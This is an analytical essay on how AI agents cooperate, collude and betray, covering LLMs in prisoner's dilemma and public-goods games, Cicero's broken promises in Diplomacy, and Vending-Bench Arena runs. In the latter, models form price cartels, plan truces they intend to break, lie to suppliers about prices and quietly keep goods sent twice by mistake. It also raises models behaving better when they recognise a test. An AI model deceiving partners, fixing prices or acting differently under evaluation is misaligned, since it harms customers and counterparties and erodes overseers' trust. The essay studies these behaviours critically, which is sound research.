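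The most cooperative models cooperated conditionally. Claude Opus 4.6 always opened with cooperation and then played something close to tit for tat. Over ten rounds, a player with its response rates would cooperate about 94 percent of the time with a constant cooperator, but only 14 percent with a constant defector. Llama 3.3 cooperated more often after a defection (22 percent) than after cooperation (14 percent), so a partner could do well by exploiting it.

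A model's overall cooperation rate therefore depends heavily on its partners. The nine most advanced models played only against scripted strategies, once for each strategy in each game. The 16 cheaper models also played each other, and several of them nearly always defected. In rounds after the first, Opus 4.6's partner had just cooperated 72 percent of the time, compared with only 50 percent for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's and its response pattern had stayed the same, Haiku would have cooperated in about 51 percent of these rounds instead of 37 percent. The models caused some of the difference in their partners' behavior, since partners that reciprocate cooperate more with a model that cooperates. Even so, the gap between Haiku's overall rate of 40 percent and Opus's 71.5 percent probably exaggerates how much the models themselves differ.

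All these models forgave few defections. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a patient player can safely forgive a third of defections, but Opus 4.6 forgave fewer than one in twenty. Affonso argues that this rate is enough to keep one lapse from leading to permanent defection. That is true in theory, but two such players caught in alternating defections would take about 22 rounds on average before one forgave, and the games lasted only ten. The forgiveness rates also include moves against constant defectors, so the models may be more lenient with a partner that usually cooperates.

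Affonso describes the Gemini 3 models as holding grudges, much like a player using grim trigger. But the evidence is that they defect immediately after a defection, which a player using tit for tat also does. We would need to see what the models did several rounds later to tell the two strategies apart.

### The last round

The prompts specified ten rounds, so a self-interested player had no reason to cooperate in the last one. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds, almost exactly its rate in the ninth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 percent of ninth rounds but never in the tenth. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of final rounds, according to experiments that Affonso cites.

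Two players who cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth get 28 points each, while two who cooperate throughout get 30 each. If only one defects in the tenth, it gets 32 and its partner gets 27. Gemini's pattern earns the most against tit for tat, because defecting from the ninth round on earns only 30 points. Affonso compares this pattern to the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player keeps up a cooperative reputation until near the end.

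The Claude models' reasoning often mentioned fairness and mutual benefit, even in the last round. Affonso takes this as a sign that training has made cooperation a goal in itself for them, but acknowledges that the models may not have reasoned backwards from the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate, however, fell from 61 to 32 percent in the last round.

### Why single rounds look so different

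Tewolde and colleagues found that five of the six models they compared nearly always defected when they met only once. Two of those five, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated 69 percent and 57 percent of the time in Affonso's study. The choice of models therefore can't explain most of the difference between the two studies' results.

Repetition explains much of how language models play the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues' agents cooperated far more when they were likely to meet again and could retaliate.

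Instructions probably explain some of the rest. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, which leaves little doubt about what a model should care about. This could be why Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever cooperated in their single-round games but did so in a third of Affonso's final rounds, where the incentives are the same. Tewolde and colleagues did not include the models that cooperated most in Affonso's final rounds, the two Claude Opus models and Sonnet 4.6, in their comparison. Running these models in single rounds with a selfish instruction would show how much they still cooperate.

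### Habit or strategy?

A model can also cooperate because it follows a fair-looking rule whatever the incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game for six players who start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool doesn't reach 120, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

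If everyone pays an equal share of the target, which is 20 units, each player keeps the other 20. If nobody pays, each can expect 40(1 − p), which is 36 units when p is 0.1 and 4 units when p is 0.9. The group should therefore pay nothing when the risk p is below one half and reach the target when it is above. When p is zero, a player gains nothing by paying.

Huynh and colleagues had groups of six copies of one model play the game. Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four paid even when there was no risk. The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted at an equal split, but removing these phrases made little difference. When told that only their own final payoff mattered, most of the models paid less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little when the risk was low and its share when the risk was high.

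Several models, when asked separately, could correctly work out which plan earned more on average at each level of risk, yet they kept paying the same amount. None of the models consistently kept its money even when its five partners never paid anything, which put the target out of reach.

When a model cooperates with copies of itself, we can't tell whether it would cooperate with anyone or is responding to its partner. Two copies that always cooperate get 3 points each in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, and so do two tit-for-tat players. We can tell the two strategies apart only by playing them against a partner that defects. By that test, Affonso's Claude models were clearly responding to their partners, at least in games as simple as these.

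### Does reasoning make models selfish?

In 2025 Li and Shirado, and separately Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reported that models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less than other models. That seems plausible, since a model needs only a few lines of reasoning to work out that defection is the better move in a single round.

Reasoning may make a model more likely to cooperate when the players will meet again, because it can also show the model what it would lose by defecting. In the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek's reasoning mode never chose to help when nobody would hear about its choice, but always did when others would hear and the game had no known end.

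Affonso's study tested two models with reasoning turned on and off. Turning it on made almost no difference, lowering cooperation from 39.8 to 39.3 percent in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5 to 26.5 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated more than the company's V3, at 37 percent compared with 31, but these are separate models and may differ in other ways. So there is good reason to expect reasoning models to cooperate less in single games, but not in every game.

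### Comparison with people

Fontana and colleagues found that several models cooperated more than people do. More recent studies compare how models and people respond to the same conditions. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each model played 20 rounds against a scripted partner, with prompts adapted from an earlier experiment with people. The partner played either a generous strategy or an extortionate one like Press and Dyson's. The researchers also varied what they told the model about the partner's reputation, and showed it a picture of the partner's face after each round.

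Three older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, responded to all of these. They cooperated 74 percent of the time with generous partners and less than half as often with extortionate ones. They cooperated 55 percent of the time when the partner's face looked pleased after mutual cooperation and sorry after exploiting the model, and 44 percent of the time when these expressions were swapped.

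People responded in the same directions as the models but much less uniformly. The partner's strategy accounted for 18 percent of the variation in people's cooperation that other factors did not explain, compared with 72 percent for GPT-4o and 96 percent for Claude 3.5. Reputation accounted for less than 2 percent among people and 66 percent for GPT-4o. Some of this difference is expected, because people differ in character, whereas every game by one model comes from the same model. Repeated runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a sample of people.

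The newer models in the study, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, relied more on the partner's strategy and reputation, and responded to emotion only in some circumstances. In the last round, some kept cooperating and others regularly defected, much as in Affonso's results.

Small open models did worse at imitating people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and called the moves "blue" and "yellow". In the human experiment they copied, people cooperated 56 percent of the time over 100 rounds with the same partner, but only 29 percent when partners kept changing. A version of Qwen 2.5 cooperated every time in both settings. Gemma cooperated 93 percent of the time with the same partner and 88 percent with changing partners. Microsoft's Phi, unlike people, cooperated more when partners changed, at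 50 percent compared with 28 percent.

Gao and Raffo seem to have run only one long game per model in each setting, so a repeat could easily give different figures. But Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also found that Llama 4 agents on their uneven network cooperated more when their partners kept changing. Neither experiment gives much support to using models in place of people to study how lasting links affect behaviour.

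### How people treat artificial partners

A cooperative model may also play with people, who don't always cooperate in return. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) describes nine experiments in which people played with either another person or an AI. They cooperated less with the AI than with another person, though they did not mistrust it.

In a single round, trusting the other player to cooperate gives a player no selfish reason to do the same, because defecting still earns more. Many people cooperate anyway because they care somewhat about the other player, but they may not care about a program that can't enjoy its points. In repeated play, a program can give them a selfish reason to cooperate only if it retaliates when they defect.

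*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) tested language-model agents with selfish, cooperative and fair personas on 1,152 people. Only the fair agents got as much cooperation from people as other humans did. These agents sometimes broke promises they had made before the game, as human players did, but they still established cooperation as the norm more effectively than the cooperative agents.

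An AI that acts for a person can make others less cooperative. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) found that people showed less trust and fairness when they knew a language model was making their partner's decisions, but behaved normally when they were unsure whether one was. Someone with an AI agent may therefore have a reason to hide it, which would make it harder for others to know whom they are dealing with.

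### Are these games a good test?

Models may recognise the game and recite what they have read about it. Giving the choices neutral labels doesn't prevent this. In replies that Affonso prints, models that had to choose between two letters wrote about cooperating and about defection being the dominant strategy, although those words do not appear in the sample prompt. The payoffs alone are evidently enough for models to recognise the game.

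Reciting the literature can't fully explain how the models played. The standard advice in the literature is to defect in a single round and reciprocate in a repeated game, and the models had presumably learned both rules. Yet in a repeated game, GPT-5 Nano followed the single-round rule, while the Claude models reciprocated.

De Melo and colleagues used a harmony game, in which cooperation is better whatever the partner does, to check whether models interpreted the payoffs correctly. Our table becomes a harmony game if defecting on a cooperator pays 2 instead of 5 and cooperating with a defector pays 2 instead of 0. A model that only repeated the standard answer to the prisoner's dilemma would wrongly defect here. The older models sometimes did, but the newer ones cooperated almost every time, so they were at least using the payoffs.

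Models may also behave better because they recognise a test, which is harder to rule out. Nothing happens to a model that loses imaginary points, and its training has rewarded answers that people approve of. Some models could cooperate often in the last round because of that training rather than any lasting concern for a partner. To find out, researchers would need to place the same choice inside ordinary work and compare the results. Affonso planned versions with cover stories but did not run them on a large scale.

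Even sincere behaviour in a matrix game may not carry over to other situations. In Affonso's study, Llama 3.3 cooperated only 20 percent of the time but had one of the higher trust scores. GPT-5 Nano, though, was lowest on both cooperation and trust, and the larger Claude models were high on both. Affonso also reports that the share a model demanded in bargaining did not depend on how cooperative it was, although the Claude models demanded less than OpenAI's newest ones.

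Closely related games can give different results. Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition helped much less when three players had to contribute to a common fund than in the prisoner's dilemma.

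## When do AI agents betray the agreements they have made?

To study betrayal, researchers need agents that can talk, make agreements and then decide whether to keep them. Defection in a matrix game usually isn't betrayal, because the model has made no promise. Many researchers have therefore used Diplomacy, a board game in which it is hard to win without allies and agreements aren't binding.

Seven players each control a country on an old map of Europe. A player who captures 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended position needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player.

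Diplomacy as a whole is zero-sum, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out, because one country can win only if the others don't. Any two players can still gain together at the expense of the other five, so their dealings are a mixed-motive game. But two allies who conquered the whole map and shared it equally would hold 17 centres each, one short of a win. They could agree to a draw, but both know from the start that neither can win outright without taking a centre from the other.

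The rules of Diplomacy allow lying. Players who plan an attack together have to hide it from the target, and *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes deception as crucial to winning. A lie told in the game is therefore poor evidence that an agent would lie at work. The game is more useful for finding out when breaking a promise benefits an agent.

### What deal-breakers gain

János Kramár, Yoram Bachrach and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran the main experiment on this question in 2022. They took agents that had learned to play the board game Diplomacy without communicating and gave them a procedure for agreeing on joint plans for the coming turn. Each agent simulates many ways the next turn might go under different deals, then looks for the deal that Nash's bargaining rule favours, which is the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022,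 *AI for the board game Diplomacy*).

In the first version, the agents could not break their deals, and they did significantly better than agents that could not negotiate.

The researchers then added two kinds of agent that could break deals. A simple deviator agreed to a plan and then chose its moves as if it had agreed to nothing. A conditional deviator assumed that its partner would keep the deal and chose the moves that best exploited this. Both beat the honest negotiators, the conditional deviators by a very wide margin.

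This fits the payoff table, in which a player gains more by defecting when it is more certain that its partner will cooperate. An honest agent's promise gives a dishonest agent that certainty.

Next, the researchers gave the honest agents two ways to defend themselves. Some stopped negotiating with any agent that had broken a deal with them. Others, called sanctioning agents, changed their goals after a betrayal and tried to reduce the breaker's prospects as well as improve their own. Both defences made breaking deals less beneficial, and sanctions worked much better than refusing to negotiate.

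A grim-trigger player refuses all further cooperation after a betrayal. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this deters betrayal if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. If the partner could also attack and hold the betrayer's payoff down to 0, the threshold would fall to 2/5. An attack in Diplomacy can do even more damage, since it may knock a country out of the game.

Finally, the researchers trained an agent over many games to find out when it could still gain by betraying sanctioning agents. It learned to break a deal only if the immediate gain was large and the partner had little power left to retaliate, which happened occasionally, late in the game. The agent kept more than 99.7 percent of its agreements and still did slightly better than the agents it played against.

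According to the press summary published by Nature Asia, the readiness to punish keeps communication mostly honest, even where conditions at first favour breaking deals. That is fair on average, but the trained agent broke agreements when it had most to gain and least to fear, which is also when its partner most needed it to be honest. Its record of hundreds of kept agreements would have given an observer very little warning.

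Sanctions also set back the agent that imposes them, because units sent to punish a traitor can't be used to win centres elsewhere. Each victim would prefer to forgive the traitor and let another agent punish it. Bachrach and Kramár found that cooperation may slowly erode when agents can stop sanctioning or can break deals themselves. They suggest that agents might need to meet again over several games or have a reputation system.

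Unlike most people who make deals, these agents agreed on exact plans in a formal language and could see every move afterwards, so nobody could dispute whether a deal had been broken.

### Was Cicero honest?

Cicero, which Meta introduced in the same year, negotiated in ordinary English. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game.

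A planning program predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves. A language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. This was supposed to keep Cicero honest, since it would describe only moves it intended to make when it sent the message. Its developers called it "largely honest and helpful", and one of them said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

Park and colleagues quote both descriptions in *AI Deception* (2023) and reject them after going through the game transcripts. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that the invasion could go ahead. In another game, it attacked Russia despite a promise of peace, and when Russia asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. It also told a player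 that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, when its servers had gone down for ten minutes.

One defense of Cicero is that a message may be true when sent and false by the time the orders are revealed, because the planner keeps searching for better moves and isn't bound by its earlier plans. This could explain the attack on Russia, but not the promise to England, which came after the agreement with Germany. Perhaps Cicero's messages had to match only the moves it was planning, and a vague offer of protection didn't contradict any of them.

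The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since Meta's developers described how they had built the system, while Park and colleagues described what happened to the people who trusted it. England relied on Cicero's promise and lost as a result, so this was a betrayal whether or not the program had anything we should call an intention. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies", because selected messages from a few games show that such betrayals happened, but not how often.

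In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. They converted the messages into a formal notation to compare what players said with what they did. Cicero consistently outplayed the people, but its communication was much weaker, which the researchers attributed to its difficulty with deception and persuasion. They concluded that it won mainly by choosing good moves.

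Their result is compatible with Park's examples, because an agent can lie without being good at it. Together they suggest that deception explains less of Cicero's success than its critics or admirers might think.

Without messages, it can be hard to tell what counts as a betrayal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes the memories of Zijlstra, a professional Diplomacy player who faced Diplodocus, another Meta agent, in a version of the game that forbids talking. Zijlstra played Austria, and early in the game Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres. Players of this version would often take that as an act of war, but the two had made no agreement for the move to break.

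### Recognising a false offer

A player can sometimes spot a false promise by working out what the other side would gain by keeping it. *Should I Trust You?* describes a program that does this for messages between human players. It extracts the moves a message proposes and uses a game-playing agent's estimates to calculate what the proposal is worth. An offer that seems too good to be true may well be a lie. Combined with clues from the wording, this method identified lies with high precision, while a language model alone wrongly flagged many honest players as liars.

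Farrell and Rabin test promises in a similar way, by checking whether the speaker would have a reason to keep its word if the listener believed it. A general-purpose model that reads only the words may miss the speaker's incentives.

Language models now play full games of Diplomacy too, but most studies report only who won. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* instead used a language model to label the tactics in a large set of games and compared them with the players' success. It also cites earlier work in which changing the prompt, without further training, turned cooperative negotiators into adversarial ones. So even if we measured how often a model breaks its agreements in Diplomacy, the rate might apply only to the prompt used.

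### Three rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, has studied agents in a more ordinary setting. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. It has to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices, deal with complaints and pay $2 a day for the site. It is told to make as much money as it can, and that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count.

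In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score. The agents in the July 2026 run were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All used human names. According to Inc. Russia, each knew that its rivals were AI agents but not which models they were.

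Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately broke the agreement by cutting its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it cut its price to $2.14 as well. Sol then complained to the management and demanded that it fine or disqualify Opus.

The agents had nobody to enforce their price deals. Management never acted on complaints, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every one got the same automatic reply: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon." Real cartels are in the same position, because courts won't enforce illegal agreements.

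Opus broke 11 deals over six games, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Opus planned some of these breaches. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* describes reasoning in which Opus offered its rivals a truce while intending to break it at once and drain their cash. Opus also became a wholesaler, offering rivals cheap stock if they charged the retail prices it wanted and threatening a price war if they refused. It noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements.

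Opus may not have gained much from this. According to TechFeed, which summarises another outlet's report, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. Sol won even though it paid customers $655 in refunds, compared with Opus's $8.54.

TechRepublic, Dagens and Vending Times wrongly gave Opus a much larger total, linking an average balance of $11,182 to the competition between the three models. Andon Labs lists that figure as Opus 5's average in the single-player test, in which it had no rivals to collude with or betray.

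### Why the price floor collapsed

The three sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and sellers charging the same price split the sales equally. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 10 bottles at a profit of 65 cents each. If one cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 30 at a profit of 64 cents each. If this ends the deal and starts a price war, the price falls to $1.50 and nobody makes a profit.

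| What the sellers do | Daily profit of the first seller | Daily profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| First seller charges $2.14, rivals $2.15 | $19.20 | $0 |
| All charge $1.50 | $0 | $0 |

A seller that keeps the deal forever can expect 6.50/(1 − δ), and one that breaks it gets $19.20 once. Keeping it therefore pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 6.50/19.20 = 0.66.

With two sellers the threshold would be 0.49, and with four it would be 0.75. It rises because each seller in a larger group gets a smaller share of the market by keeping the deal but could still take all of it by cheating. Slow detection also makes cheating more attractive. If the rivals needed two days to notice the cut, the three sellers would need a δ of 0.81.

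Customers switch less quickly than the model assumes, but Opus lost all its water sales overnight, which suggests that the difference is small. If a price one cent lower attracted only half of the customers, the cheat would make $9.60 and the threshold would fall to 0.32.

These thresholds all look easy to meet. If each day were a round and the simulation ended at a random time, after a year on average, δ would be about 0.997. A patient seller should then have kept the deal, so we need another explanation for why Sol broke it straight away.

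The agents knew when the year would end, so by backward induction the deal should collapse from the first day. Language models' play in ten-round games shows that they don't always reason this far. If Sol had expected its rivals to keep the deal until somebody broke it, it would have done best to wait and cheat on the last day.

Sol may also have expected little punishment, and if so it was right. Opus matched the new price the next day but did not start a price war. If all three had then stayed at $2.14, each would have made $6.40 a day, only 10 cents less than before. At that rate, Sol would have taken 127 days to lose its one-day gain of $12.70. Against rivals that only match a price cut, keeping the deal pays only if δ is above 0.99.

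Every seller has the same reason to undercut $2.14. If one seller cut its price by a cent each day and the others followed, the price would fall almost to cost in about two months. A seller that foresaw this would be less willing to make the first cut.

Rivalry could have weakened the deal further. TechRepublic describes each model's task as making more money than the others. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, agents in the Arena were threatened with shutdown in their prompt if they earned too little compared with their rivals, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report. If the agents in July had similar instructions, they were not playing only for profit. If all three keep the price deal, they gain the same amount and nobody gets ahead. Undercutting puts the cheat $19.20 ahead of each rival, and a price war in which nobody earns anything preserves that lead.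 An agent that cares only about its rank therefore has no reason to keep the deal, however high δ is.

If a real enforcer had fined Sol more than $12.70 for each day of undercutting, Sol's price cut would have been unprofitable, even on the last day. The contracts in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments worked this way.

### A kept price deal has victims

Sol should not have been more loyal to the agreement, because the sellers' profit comes entirely from customers who had no part in it. The 30 customers in the example pay a total of $64.50 a day at $2.15 a bottle, but would pay $45 at $1.50. The $19.50 difference is the sellers' entire profit.

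An earlier Arena run suggests what happens when such a deal holds. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of a bottle of water to $3, Futurism reported in February 2026. Such collusion requires the same qualities that would make an agent a good partner in an honest business, such as keeping its word, expecting others to keep theirs and thinking long term. Pricing algorithms had already learned to collude without communicating, but language models can also propose terms, explain them and threaten anyone who refuses.

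The number of agreements an agent breaks is a poor measure of how well it behaves. Opus 5 behaved badly both in joining cartels and in betraying them. An agent that joined the same cartels and kept every promise would score perfectly on this measure but do its customers more harm.

### Newer models, fewer cartels and more lies

Successive Claude models have differed in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than its predecessors and showed none of their deceptive behaviour. Claude Fable 5, tested in June, was the only agent to initiate collusion in five Arena games. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its reasoning that a proposal was "technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant". Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games.

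In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of them colluded, and that Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about 30 times. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with $10,530 on average, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three balances are higher than the July figures reported by TechFeed, so the agents evidently didn't need a cartel to make money, though the July figures came from different models.

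The agents did lie to their suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus then told a competing wholesaler that it was already paying $1.00, and the wholesaler matched that price. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that was charging it $2.55 to match a price of $2.45. Soon afterwards, it told another supplier that it already had the $2.45 price.

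Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices.

Some of the behaviour was closer to betrayal than to bluffing. GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw and kept goods a supplier had forgotten to charge for. Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. When suppliers sent the same order twice by mistake, Grok 4.7 kept quiet and wrote this into its notes as a policy.

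These models may have treated rivals and suppliers differently because their training warns specifically against price-fixing. The difference also fits the incentives. A rival sees a price cut the next day and can respond. A supplier can't check what another supplier charges, and if it never finds out that a customer lied, it can't punish the customer or warn anyone else. In the terms used for reputation, q is close to zero, so honesty isn't profitable for the customer, however patient it is.

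Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because models in the same position behaved differently. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, never lied in its runs and earned $15,515 on average in the single-player test, more than any of the three.

### How far to trust the vending machine results

The figures for broken deals come from six games with the same three models. Because the agents respond to each other, a change in one model's early behavior could have altered the rest of a game. The totals also depend on how many deals each model made. A model that broke 11 deals might be a better partner than Kimi, which broke one, if that model had made 100 deals and Kimi only one.

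The instructions rewarded profit and mentioned no other duty, so the games test what models do under pressure more than what they do by default. People running real businesses face customers who can leave, suppliers who talk to each other and courts that can punish fraud. The simulation left out most of these constraints, and its powerless management gave the agents good reason to think misconduct had no consequences.

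Nearly everything known about these runs also comes from Andon Labs, which built the simulation, chose which messages to quote and decided what counted as a broken truce. The newspapers and trade sites that repeated the July figures did not check them independently, as their shared mistake about the $11,182 shows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes its Vending-Bench scores from Andon's public leaderboard. It counts somewhat in Andon's favour that it also publishes results that make a model look better than its predecessor, such as those for Opus 4.8.

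The agents also knew they were in a simulation. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers acknowledged this and regard the results as individual observations, not a firm basis for ranking models by reliability. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that the results still shouldn't be dismissed. People who lie in a board game usually know that they mustn't lie at work, and he says nobody has yet shown that current models reliably make the same distinction. The best test would be to give the same models real suppliers, real money and a manager who answers complaints, and see which promises they keep.
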